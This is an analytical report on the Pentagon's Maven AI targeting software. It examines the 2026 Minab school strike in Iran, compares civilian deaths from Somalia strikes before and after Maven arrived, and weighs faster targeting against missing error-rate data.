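On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main American target database still listed the site as military. Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials who described a Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg.

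Commercial satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound by 2017, and painted walls and a football pitch in 2018. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the target database. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, targeting staff used a picture about seven years old that did not show the school. Other images of about that age did show it, so the picture may have been older than reported, or nobody may have looked at it closely.

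Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory records. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". No evidence has emerged that the software malfunctioned. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, as early as March, officials had told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Even if the software worked as designed, staff may have relied on it for a check it was never built to make. The "does not check" row of a release sheet is meant to prevent this misunderstanding.

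Better image recognition would not have helped with the old picture, because even a perfect recogniser can only identify what was there when the picture was taken. Somebody had to order a new image or find the 2019 note, and staff had little time for either. Maven helped cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams, which had lost staff, reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. American procedure also treats target vetting, a separate check of the underlying intelligence, as optional. It is unclear whether anyone did this check for Minab, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Shanahan, by then retired, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

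### Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases can't show whether such software makes harm more or less common overall. In *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of his article, Shabibi (2026) tries to find out by comparing American strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when, according to Manson, Maven arrived at Baledogle air base. The table gives the figures as Bot Mutiny reports them, with deaths per strike added.

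| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional deaths come from the increase in strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for about 19. The change in the last row, from roughly nine strikes out of 64 to 31 out of 153, is weak evidence of a real difference, because a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in four if the true share had stayed the same.

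Other things changed at around the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. In 2019 Africa Command attributed the growing number of strikes to its Somali partners, saying they had become more capable and were finding more targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019).

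Maven is meant to find more targets faster, so it may well have contributed to the number of strikes. The data can't show how much, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The article acknowledges that large conclusions about the role of AI are nearly impossible to draw, though its headline suggests otherwise. The analysis supports the article's narrower statement that no evidence shows the software reduced harm, but it provides no good evidence that the software increased harm either.

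The article contains no reply from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson called the technology critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but gave no figures on Somalia.

### What the systems offer in return

The best-supported benefit is speed, such as the 81-fold saving of people's time in the search for Chinese missile sites. Much larger savings have been claimed for the war with Iran. In remarks carried by Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq had taken 50 to 100 people six months, while in the Iran war one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. That is less than a thousandth of the labour per target, which is hard to believe as a like-for-like comparison. It probably leaves out the people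 who had built up the target records over many years, and Minab shows what can happen when those records are not kept up to date.

Software also finds things that people overlook, such as the vehicle at Barisha. The same ability could reveal a missile launcher or a school. After Minab, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. If the tools work, they could help prevent the kind of mistake that killed the children at Minab. Nobody has reported how many of the anomalies were real, or how many outdated records the tools missed.

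Whether faster targeting protects civilians depends on how a force uses the time it saves. Staff who finish a target list in minutes could spend the remaining hours checking each site. American forces instead struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, and officials told Bloomberg that the pace had left less time for checks.

No published error rates could settle the argument. The Pentagon hasn't released Maven's miss rate or false alarm rate for any campaign, and the 18th Airborne Corps figures are too poorly documented to use instead. Records of how people perform without such software are just as sparse, and people working without it also hit wooden tanks in Kosovo and an embassy in Belgrade. The military could test both approaches on past sites whose true use is now known. It could give the same old records and images to one team with the software and another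 without it, then count each team's errors and hours.
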